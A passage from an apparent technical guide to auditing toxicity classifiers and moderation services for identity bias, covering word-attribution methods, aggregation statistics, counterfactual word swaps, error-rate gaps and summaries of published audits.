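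**Number of samples.** Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) cites work that lists random sampling and the closeness setting among the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Rerunning LIME with another random seed takes little compute and shows whether its explanation of a given comment is stable. Balkır and colleagues used about 100 altered versions per word for each score. If all versions counted equally, a proportion near 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.05, so a difference of 0.1 between two words in one comment could easily be chance.

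Signed attributions show whether each word raises or lowers the toxicity score. Software that explains the predicted class reverses the signs when the prediction is "not toxic", so it is best to have it explain the toxicity score for every comment. Unsigned values show only how much each word affects the score. They are enough for a first search for suspect words, but a practitioner then needs signed values to learn the direction of each word's effect.

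### Choosing by access

If the full model is available, a linear classifier can be explained from its weights alone. For a network, integrated gradients on the log-odds are a sensible default because the word attributions can be checked: they should sum to the difference in log-odds between the comment and the baseline. Running occlusion on the same comments takes little compute. A large gap between the two results suggests an interaction between words, duplicate words or an unsuitable baseline, and reading the comment usually shows which.

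If a classifier returns only scores, as a commercial service might, occlusion should come first. It needs one scoring per word plus one for the full comment. SHAP or LIME can follow for the comments that matter most, but they need hundreds or thousands of scorings for each. If the suspect word is already known, four scorings are enough. An auditor can split the comment into the word and everything else, then score it with both parts, with each part alone and with neither. These scores give the occlusion value, the Shapley value for that two-way split and the interaction, as in the example. These methods don't cover moderation by language models that reason before they answer. Wang and colleagues left out such models because the models' predictions depended mainly on the intermediate reasoning and not directly on the comment.

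When a classifier returns only labels, deleting a single word seldom changes the label, and even when it does, much of the information in the score is lost. At a threshold of 0.5, the example becomes three harmless texts and one toxic text, and every method gives N and W the same result. Necessity and sufficiency suit this situation because they need only labels, but they require many generated texts. Balkır and colleagues generated 66,120 texts to explain 120 sentences. If users can change the tool's threshold, they can label the same text at seven thresholds, each chosen to halve the remaining range. This gives the hidden score to within 0.01, so they can use the score-based methods again.

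## Finding suspect words across many comments

A word-level explanation covers one comment. If "Muslim" gets an attribution of 0.30 in a harmless comment, the classifier may react to the word everywhere, or only in combination with the other words in that comment. To find out, a practitioner explains the classifier's scores for many comments, combines each word's attributions and ranks the words. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of comments and the method of combining attributions.

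### Choosing the comments

The quickest place to look is among confident false positives, comments labelled harmless that received very high toxicity scores, because something in each of them misled the classifier. But because these comments were selected for their high scores, a word can top a list drawn from them and still have little effect in the thousands of harmless comments that scored below the threshold. The list also leaves out words that raise scores without pushing comments over the threshold. If raters overlooked an insult, it will wrongly appear on the list as a suspect word.

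A sample of harmless comments that mention a group gives a fairer estimate of how the classifier treats discussion of that group, because it includes comments the classifier did not flag. But someone has to choose the groups first, so the sample can't reveal a reaction to a group nobody thought of.

A random sample of live traffic contains what a site's users actually write. Ordinary insults will dominate its ranking, as they should, and many group words will be too rare to judge. For example, a word that occurs in one comment in 1,000 will appear in only about ten comments in a sample of 10,000. Explaining that sample by occlusion takes 410,000 scorings if each comment has 40 words.

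It makes sense to look for suspect words in harmless comments that the classifier confidently labels toxic, measure how much each word affects the toxicity scores of harmless comments that mention it, and use live traffic to see how often the problem arises.

Filtering comments by length can change which words rank as most toxic. In *Feature-level Approach for the Evaluation of Text Classification Models*, Bracamonte, Hidano and colleagues compared an original and a debiased toxicity model on Wikipedia comments containing identity words. "Gay" appeared among the top toxic words once they filtered out very short comments. They then plotted the word's attribution in every comment that contained it, which showed a difference in scatter that an average alone would have hidden. The original model's values were widely scattered and more often pointed towards toxicity, while the debiased model's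 values lay closer to zero.

### Adding up or averaging

The basic rule is to add up a word's attributions and divide by the number of times it occurred:

average attribution of *w* = (sum of the attributions of *w*) / (occurrences of *w*)

The division matters a great deal, as two invented words show:

| Word | Occurrences | Average attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.04 | 20.0 |
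| B | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

A ranks far above B by sum but far below it by average. The sum measures how much a word adds to scores across the whole sample, and the average measures how much a typical mention adds to a comment's score. The average is the better starting point for a bias audit, because a small group's name can have a severe effect per mention and still have a small sum.

Both rules go wrong in predictable ways. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) studied them in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* using Anchor, a method that keeps one word and varies the others. If the classification almost always stays the same, the word is an anchor. On toy reviews, ranking words by how often they were anchors put "it", "the", "to" and "this" in the top ten. Ranking them by the share of their occurrences in which they were anchors produced "tipping", "mouths" and "stains".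 Common words occur so often that noise alone can put them at the top of a sum, and a word that occurs only once gets a perfect average if it is an anchor that one time.

Their simplest repair drops words with fewer than five occurrences. They also propose a probabilistic score, which at their chosen setting ranks words by

2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (the word's share of all non-anchors)

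If "the" makes up 2% of anchors and 6% of non-anchors, its score is −2 percentage points. A word that makes up 2% of anchors and 0.5% of non-anchors scores 3.5 percentage points.

To compare the rankings, Mor and colleagues deleted each ranking's top words and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. Ranking by plain averages did worst. However, the test favours common words, because deleting a rare word leaves most documents unchanged. It is therefore reasonable for testing what drives a model overall, but poor for finding a rare group word that the model always penalises.

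In the same paper, running the published Anchor code on 10,000 documents took almost two days. Mor and colleagues cut the time by a factor of up to 30 after optimising the code, partly by accepting rougher explanations of each document, with little loss of quality in the final ranking. Errors in individual explanations partly cancel when averaged, so if computing time is fixed, it is usually better to explain more comments than to explain each one more precisely.

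The analyst also has to choose whether to keep the signs when averaging attributions. *NormLime* (2019) averages absolute values, so a word with an attribution of +0.20 in half its comments and −0.20 in the other half gets 0.20, while its signed average is zero. Signed averages suit a search for words that raise toxicity scores. A second column of absolute averages will pick out words whose effect depends on context.

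One list for all comments may also be too coarse. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025), which studied machine-written dialogue, found that separate word lists for different kinds of utterance matched individual predictions better than a single list.

### Minimum counts and intervals

An average from five comments is weak evidence. Suppose the attributions of word A have a standard deviation of 0.10 and those of word B have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of occurrences, is 0.0045 for A and 0.11 for B. The 95% interval for A runs from 0.031 to 0.049. For B, using the larger multiplier that five observations require, it runs from −0.01 to 0.61, so B may have a large effect or none.

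Ranking by the lower end of the interval puts A first again and leaves B to be investigated with more comments. A word with an average of 0.04 and A's spread must occur about 27 times before the interval excludes zero, so a minimum of around 30 occurrences is a reasonable default for an open search. This minimum should not apply to group words the practitioner already cares about. If "bisexual" occurs only eight times, the remedy is to collect more harmless comments containing it.

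A search through many words will turn up false positives even when each word has an interval. Among 5,000 words with no real effect, about 125 will have a 95% interval entirely above zero by chance. Rechecking the listed words on comments the practitioner didn't use to make the list will weed out most of the false positives.

Occurrences of a word are also often not independent. Ten mentions in one comment, or a hundred comments from one user, are weak evidence of how the classifier treats the word in general. It is safer to average the word's scores within each comment first, then compute the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole comments, or whole users where the data identify them.

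### A fixed list or an open search

A practitioner who uses a fixed list of identity terms can gather enough examples of each word, compare related words and repeat the audit later. However, the audit can only find bias involving words that the list's compiler thought to include.

An open search ranks every word, and a person then decides which ones should not affect the score. The paper on NLPGuard, a method for correcting classifiers, reports that up to 23% of the most predictive words named protected attributes such as gender or religion. Bracamonte and colleagues examined a sentiment model for film reviews that was 94% accurate on reviews with gender-related words, and found "women" among the top words for a negative review. When they changed "people" to "women" in a neutral sentence about a film, the model's output changed from positive to negative.

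A ranking gives each word one average, so it combines "black" in "black humour" with "black" in "a black woman" unless someone separates them. Bracamonte and colleagues therefore display each occurrence with the words around it, a format called keyword in context. Reading 20 or 30 of these lines for each suspect word takes minutes and often explains a surprising rank.

The two approaches work best together: the fixed list for known risks, and the open ranking for words to add to it.

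### Tracing a suspect word to the training data

Ranking words by importance does not show which training examples led the classifier to react to them. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combines word attributions with instance attribution, which estimates how strongly each training example influenced a given prediction. For each misclassified text, the method retrieves the most and least influential training examples and finds the word in each that contributed most to its influence. Counting these words over many misclassified texts produces a ranked list, which can include words that the misclassified texts do not contain.

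They tried this with BERT, trained on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Reading the influential tweets without highlighting revealed nothing obvious. After words from a hate-speech lexicon were removed, integrated gradients ranked the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&" highest in misclassified tweets. The combined method gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

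To check these words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues masked each of them in tweets that contained it and counted how often the predicted label changed:

| Masked word or sign | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| white | 33.3% |
| you | 13.6% |
| the | 12.7% |
| is | 12.5% |
| : | 11.1% |
| @ | 10.5% |
| ! | 7.6% |
| & | 7.1% |
| trash | 5.0% |
| A random word | 1.8% |

Punctuation is the clearest discovery, since nobody would put a colon on a list of suspect words. The figure for "white" is harder to interpret because "white trash" is an insult, and masking one of its words should change some predictions.

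The combined method also did well in tests where the researchers already knew what was misleading the model. In film reviews containing a rating such as "8/10", the model used the number as a shortcut. Integrated gradients put a number among the top five words for 78% of the reviews, and the combination that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used for the tweets did so for 98%. In a small study, nine graduate students looked for misleading words that the researchers had planted in training data. They identified 3.7% of them with influential examples alone, 31.6% with word attributions and 47.0% with both. The method requires the model, its training data and a set of test texts on which the shortcut causes errors. The test texts are often the hardest to get.

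### An audit with access to scores only

Of these, outsiders who study a commercial service have only test texts. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used them to audit five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The audit sent over five million queries between March and August 2024.

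The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain, a collection of short posts, contain mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contain more implicit hate, such as stereotypes stated without slurs. The audit covered eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

The first experiment compared each service's decisions with the datasets' labels. The table gives false positives as a share of harmless texts and false negatives as a share of toxic ones.

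| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | ToxiGen: false positives | ToxiGen: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's ToxiGen figures are inconsistent. The paper reports an accuracy of 70.3%, but these error rates imply 80.6% on a test set that is half toxic.

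Half the texts in every set were toxic, which makes the services look better than they would on a real site. If 8% of comments were toxic and the error rates were the same as on Civil Comments, about a third of the comments Perspective flagged would be harmless, as would 87% of those Google flagged. The real shares may be even higher, because the researchers kept only the Civil Comments texts on which all raters agreed.

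For each group, they then calculated an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text outscores a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. They used a "pinned" version, which mixes the group's texts with an equal number from the whole dataset. These are the results on Civil Comments:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
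| LGBTQIA+ | 85% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| Black | 86% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 87% |
| Muslim | 89% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Jewish | 91% | 58% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Asian | 92% | 72% | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Female | 95% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 94% |
| Latinx | 95% | 73% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| Disabled | 96% | 45% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

Four of the five services had their two lowest values for LGBTQIA+ and Black people. Google was the exception, with a value below chance for disabled people. It also flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. Some other values are based on few texts, such as the 130 from Civil Comments about Latinx people, compared with 6,170 about women.

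In the second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They applied 34 neutral pairs to 25,738 short template sentences and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain. LGBTQIA+ words raised scores in every service. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, while the general label "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. Disabled people appeared in none of the templates and in only 31 HateXplain sentences, too few to support any conclusion about them.

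The gaps for Black people were small, and Latinx words often scored lower than their counterparts. This may be partly because all these comparisons used "white" as the counterpart, and that word can raise toxicity scores too. In the paper's illustration, "Being White is fun" averages 0.33 across the services, against 0.31 for "Black", 0.24 for "Latinx" and 0.21 for "Asian". The gap between "Black" and "white" can therefore be small even if both words raise scores sharply.

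**SHAP.** The third experiment looked for the words behind the errors. The researchers computed SHAP values for the false positives and false negatives in ToxiGen and HateXplain, grouped near-synonyms such as "woman" and "women", and averaged the values within each group of words. These were among the top five for false positives on ToxiGen:

- Perspective: "black", "queer", "terrorist"
- OpenAI: "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim", "Christians"
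- Google: "Mormon", "Hindu", "weapon"
- Amazon: "homosexuality", "Caucasian", "dumb"

For Google, 26 of the top 50 words were identity terms. The open ranking also included "Israeli" and "Mohammed", which were not among the 34 pairs. In false negatives, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered toxicity scores, so a hateful text could go undetected because it contained pleasant words.

"Black" is the paper's leading example of a group word that services rely on, but the SHAP evidence for it is limited. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of ToxiGen's roughly 3,900 harmless texts, so the ranking rests on about 47 comments. The top five words also include "are", which suggests that noise can rank highly with so few comments. Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP only to errors, so the averages don't show how "black" affected the harmless texts that Perspective passed.

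Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives alongside their SHAP values. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. They judged another 13% of Perspective's to be hateful after all, which shows how much labelling mistakes can distort a list built from false positives.

SHAP alone took more than a million queries, even though it covered only the errors in two datasets. At Perspective's limit of one query a second, a million queries take 11.6 days, and the SHAP runs for Perspective and Microsoft each took two weeks of continuous requests. Microsoft charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, or $400 per million. An auditor with less time could get most of the group-level findings from the first two experiments, then compute SHAP values for a few hundred comments that contain the suspect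 words.

All these results describe the services as they stood in 2024. The first two experiments gave consistent results when repeated that summer, but OpenAI's model dated from March 2023 and Google's from August 2023, while Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective disclosed no model date. A newer, narrower audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), tested four general language models and four moderation systems on three slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities, and the moderation systems had no clear advantage. Slurs are harder to classify than neutral group words, so the audit does not show that the 2024 error rates still hold, but it does show that newer systems have not solved the wider problem.

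### What single words miss

Some patterns in a classifier's output involve many words. Negative sentiment, for instance, can come from "terrible", "lazy" or hundreds of other adjectives, most of them too rare to give a reliable average. Concept-based explanations group such words and measure how the idea they share affects the classifier's output.

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, asked whether a classifier treats praise and criticism alike for different groups. They used an open model trained on Civil Comments with a method for reducing identity bias. Their technique, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

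1. Write short sentences that express the concept, such as "Gay people are [adjective]", with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment.
2. Pass them through the network and average its internal representations of 50 randomly chosen sentences. The average is a direction, *v*, that stands for the concept.
3. For each of 1,000 unrelated tweets, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the toxicity score before its conversion to a probability. The rate of change is *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*r*) · *v*, where *r* is the network's representation of tweet *x* and *h* turns it into the score.
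4. Record the share of tweets for which *S*(*x*) is positive. Repeat with 100 different directions and average the shares.

A value of 1 means the concept raises the score in every tweet, and 0 means it never does. The table gives the averages for the toxicity label.

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
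| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With "these people", criticism raises the classifier's score and praise does not, as they should. With "gay people" or "Black people", even strong praise raises it. For "disabled people", Nejadgholi and colleagues found that the classifier reacts weakly even to very negative adjectives, which may let abuse through. A ranking of words that raise scores would never flag that group.

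TCAV counts how often the score would rise, not by how much, so a value of 0.93 could reflect a large effect or a tiny one. The experiment also used only one sentence pattern. The method requires access to the network's internal layers, so it can't be used on services that return only scores.

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, drop TCAV's assumption that a concept corresponds to one fixed direction. They train a second network, *g*, to recognise a concept such as insult, threat or identity attack, and compare its gradient with that of the toxicity classifier, *f*:

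concept gradient = (∇*g* · ∇*f*) / ‖∇*g*‖²

The result estimates how much the toxicity score changes when the concept becomes slightly stronger. On Civil Comments, the value for "insult" averaged −0.116 in harmless comments that the classifier labeled correctly and −0.038 in those it mislabeled. According to the paper, a negative value for harmless comments indicates that strengthening the concept would move the classifier away from the non-toxic label. But the paper's formula averages absolute values, which cannot be negative, so it is unclear exactly what these numbers measure.

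Garg and colleagues then tried to trace the classifier's 232 errors to particular words. They asked a language model to name the words responsible and grouped the 786 candidates by similarity. This method is quick, but the words are the language model's guesses about another model, and the researchers did not test them by deletion or substitution. They also trained a classifier on 4,000 comments and then added 1,000 generated toxic sentences that avoided one group of the suspect words. On 200 new texts, false positives rose from 9 to 15 and false negatives stayed at 9. The difference of six texts is small, but it does not support the paper's claim that the added sentences reduced errors.

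## Confirming a suspicion by swapping words and comparing error rates

A high attribution for a word is a reason to suspect bias, but it doesn't confirm it. Attribution measures how the score changes when the word is missing, so it doesn't show whether another group's name in the same place would have raised the score just as much. It also doesn't show whether the classifier makes more mistakes because of the word. An attribution of 0.15 may never push a comment over the threshold, and a large one may even be correct, as it is for "women" in "I hate women".

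Two tests can confirm the suspicion. In a substitution test, an auditor isolates the effect of the group word by replacing it with another, leaving the rest of the text alone and recording the change in score. The auditor can also compare how often the classifier is wrong about comments that mention the group and about comments that don't, which shows how its errors affect people who write about the group.

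### Templates and real comments

The simplest substitution test uses sentences written for the purpose. Dixon and colleagues inserted 50 identity terms into the same set of short sentence patterns. Two of these patterns, shown in Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, are "I am" followed by the term, which is harmless, and "I hate" followed by the term, which is toxic. The full set has about 77,000 sentences, or roughly 1,500 for each term, and half are toxic. Every term appears in the same patterns, so a difference in score between two terms can only come from the terms themselves. Each sentence's pattern also determines whether it is toxic, so the test needs no raters.

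Template sentences are short, blunt and less realistic than actual comments, and they cover only the terms on the list. When Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective on templates and on Civil Comments, they found more bias and more variation between groups in the real comments. The groups with the worst results on the templates also had the worst results on the real comments, so templates are a good first check for large effects tied to particular words.

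The alternative is to swap terms in comments that people actually wrote. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a classifier fair in this sense, which they name counterfactual token fairness, if no swap of one identity term for another changes the score by more than a chosen margin. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the size of the change over all the swapped versions *x*′ of a comment *x*:

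gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|

A network trained on Wikipedia comments was tested on harmless comments of at most ten tokens (words or punctuation marks) from another forum. A word swap changed the toxicity score by an average of 0.14 on these comments and 0.18 on harmless template sentences.

A closely related measure is individual unfairness, which Wang and colleagues use in their study of explanations. It is the gap between a text's score and its average score when other groups replace the one it mentions. If there are *K* other groups,

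IU(*x*) = |*f*(*x*) − (1/*K*) · Σ *f*(*x*′)|

Both measures can be computed for a single text, whereas an error rate requires a set of labelled texts. They take the absolute value at different steps, which can change the result considerably. Garg and colleagues report their network's scores for "Some people are …" with five endings. The last three columns below are calculated from those scores. The difference column is signed, and its absolute value is the individual unfairness.

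| Ending | Score | Average of the other four | Difference | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.20 | +0.78 | 0.78 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.33 | +0.13 | 0.39 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| Christian | 0.04 | 0.44 | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| straight | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.42 | 0.42 |

The two measures agree for "gay" but not for "Muslim", because the score for "Muslim" lies between the high score for "gay" and the low scores for "Christian" and "straight", so the differences partly cancel. The row for "Jewish" is the most misleading. Its score of 0.28 is far too high for a statement that some people are Jewish, and the sentence seems to get slightly favourable treatment only because "gay" pulls up the average.

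It therefore helps to keep the sign, report the raw score for every group, and add a version that names no group, such as "Some people are tall". Without that version, a classifier that penalises every group equally would pass the test. The comparisons with "white" in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues had the same weakness.

### Swaps that change the meaning

A classifier should score "That's so gay" as more toxic than "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group, since the classifier must then miss an insult or flag a harmless remark.

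Such pairs are common enough to distort a test. A swap changed the network's score by an average of 0.241 on toxic comments and 0.14 on harmless ones, and some of the larger change on toxic comments was probably justified. The researchers also trained a version of the network to score a comment nearly the same before and after a swap. This version missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric swap.

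Their remedy is to test harmless comments separately and rely mainly on those results. If a comment is harmless, most versions of it that name another group will be harmless too. Attacks that depend on a stereotype are more likely to be among the toxic comments, because people usually aim a stereotype at the group it is about. But a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when the swap turns it into "white power".

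Some swaps produce nonsense. Replacing one word in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", and the mismatch may affect the classifier's score. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) addresses this by changing several group-related words together. Swaps can also fail when a word has two meanings, as when a program turns "a straight answer" into "a gay answer". Swapping only within a category, such as one religion for another, removes many of these cases, and short comments contain fewer words that contradict the new group.

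A person should still read a sample of the swapped texts and discard the invalid ones, ideally before looking at the scores. A tester who knows the scores may be tempted to throw out inconvenient pairs.

### Error rates and their uncertainty

The false positive gap is the share of harmless comments about a group that the classifier flags, minus the share of other harmless comments that it flags. The false negative gap is the share of toxic comments about the group that the classifier misses, minus the share of other toxic comments that it misses. Neither requires swapping words, so both can cover comments that refer to a group without using a listed word. But they require reliable labels and enough comments about each group.

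Take an invented example. A classifier flags 24 of 200 harmless comments that mention a group, and 10 of 200 harmless comments that don't. The rates are 12% and 5%, so the gap is 7 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.0277

and the 95% interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 2.77, or roughly 1.6 to 12.4 points. The data make a gap of zero implausible, but they can't distinguish a small problem from a severe one. As a ratio, the group's rate is 2.4 times the other, with an interval from about 1.2 to 4.9. Samples of 800 each would halve the width of the interval for the gap. With samples of 50 and the same rates, it would run from about −4 to 18 points and settle nothing.

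Testing many groups produces false alarms, just as ranking many words does. If a classifier treats nine groups identically and the tests are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. A gap found this way therefore also needs a second sample to confirm it.

A swap can then show how much of the gap comes from the word. Suppose the tester replaces the group's name in the 200 comments that mention it. Of the 24 flagged comments, 14 fall below the threshold, and 2 others rise above it. The classifier now flags 12 of the 200, or 6%. Replacing the name therefore removes 6 points of the 7-point gap. The other point remains, perhaps because discussions of this group are more heated.

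Swapping also gives a more precise estimate, because it compares each comment with itself. Only the 16 comments whose decision changed contribute to the difference. The interval for the 6-point effect runs from about 2.2 to 9.8 points, which is narrower than the interval for the original gap, even without any new comments.

### How a threshold hides or creates a gap

All these rates depend on the threshold. If the classifier in the example flags no harmless comments at a threshold of 0.9, the gap disappears, but the scores are unchanged and the gap will return if a site chooses 0.5. A threshold can also exaggerate a trivial difference in scores. If harmless comments about one group all score 0.51 and those about another all score 0.49, a threshold of 0.5 produces a gap of 100 percentage points.

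Borkan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one. They calculate it three times for each group, each time changing where the toxic and harmless texts come from. "Background" means all texts that don't mention the group.

| Measure | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier can't separate toxic from harmless texts about this group |
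| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The group | Background | Harmless texts about the group outscore toxic texts about others, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | The group | Toxic texts about the group score below harmless texts about others, so false negatives are likely |

Eight invented scores show the difference. Two harmless texts about a group score 0.3 and 0.6, and two toxic ones score 0.7 and 0.9. Among the background texts, two harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.5 and 0.8. The subgroup AUC is 1 because both toxic texts about the group outscore both harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0.75, because the harmless group text at 0.6 outscores the toxic background text at 0.5, which puts one of the four pairs in the wrong order. No single threshold can classify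 all eight texts correctly, because one low enough to catch the toxic text at 0.5 will also flag the harmless text at 0.6.

Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed the "pinned" AUC, a single score for each group, which Hartmann and colleagues used in their audit. According to Borkan and colleagues, this score is distorted when groups differ in their share of toxic texts, and a single number can hide biases that point in opposite directions. Their three measures don't depend on the proportion of toxic to harmless texts.

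On the templates, the first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay" but a BPSN AUC of only 0.57. In a later version, which Jigsaw trained on additional harmless comments, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual".

That improvement looks smaller on another of their measures, the negative average equality gap. This is the probability that a harmless text about the group outscores a harmless background text, minus one half, so zero means no shift. For "gay" it barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47. The newer model's scores for harmless sentences with "gay" had fallen enough to avoid many confusions with toxic sentences, but they were still higher than the scores for other harmless sentences in 97% of comparisons. A site that uses a low threshold could still see a large false positive gap.

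### What recent audits found

Both tests also work on moderation services whose inner workings are secret. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) compared false positive rates in five systems: Perspective, the moderation services of Google and OpenAI, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. Developers use such filters to block a language model's output before a user sees it, so a false positive can remove part of a story as well as a comment.

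The audit covered nine groups and seven datasets. Four datasets, with about 544,000 texts, contain comments, posts and templates. The other three have 23,722 texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. The researchers labeled the summaries by age rating, treating anything suitable for 13-year-olds (PG-13 or its television equivalent) as acceptable. They divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. The table shows the worst-treated group for the three systems that return a yes/no decision.

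| System | Comments, posts and templates | Mostly film and television summaries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

The ratio of 5.05 is relative to a low base rate. OpenAI's service flagged only about 3% of the acceptable texts in the second column, so its rate for texts about men was around 15%. Claude's was about 25%. The word "men" isn't necessarily the cause. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from this material and found violence in 29. They had tagged films as being about men partly from lists of films about kings, princes and brothers, and such films may contain more fighting. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the excess to the group alone.

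The result for non-Christian religions is more consistent. In a regression that controlled for text length, slurs and the other groups mentioned, texts that mentioned these religions had 3.1 times the odds of being wrongly flagged by OpenAI, 3.8 times by Claude and 5.4 times by Llama Guard. Perspective and Google, which return scores, also gave these texts higher scores. The regression did not control for topic or tone.

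False negatives were the larger problem on the streaming platform Twitch. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which screens Twitch's live chat. They used bots to post over 107,000 comments from four hate-speech datasets in private streams. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and blocked 16% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught only 6% and 7%.

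Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful comments that Twitch's AutoMod had let through and replaced the neutral group names with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110, which suggests that it relies heavily on slurs to detect hate. This swap would be invalid in a fairness test because a slur changes a comment's meaning, but it is a good way to find out what the filter responds to. They also chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines permit such uses. Because the statements used only 20 phrases, these percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary chat.

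Comparing groups on Twitch is difficult because another filter removes some messages before they reach AutoMod. AutoMod's filter for sex, sexuality and gender caught 17.5% of the relevant hate, but the earlier filter had already removed 54.8% of those messages. For disability, AutoMod caught 10.6% and the earlier filter only 6.1%. An auditor who looked at AutoMod alone would badly underestimate the difference in protection between the two groups.

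Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran the largest template test so far in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, sending over 1.3 million generated sentences about 125 groups to seven systems. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named a group and added one of 55 hostile phrases. Some also ended with a call to act against the group. Each group appeared in 7,668 hateful sentences. The sets of positive and neutral sentences were smaller. The table shows the average hate scores that six of the systems gave two groups for the same hateful sentences.

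| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.12 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.08 |

Differences within a row are easier to interpret than differences within a column, because the systems' scores don't share a scale. OpenAI's service distinguishes the two groups far more sharply than the others. Whether that is an error depends on the company's policy, since many definitions of hate speech include attacks on religion but not on political outlook.

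Fasching and Lelkes also found that OpenAI's service flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.629, whichever group the text mentions. The decisions can still be unequal because the scores themselves differ between groups.

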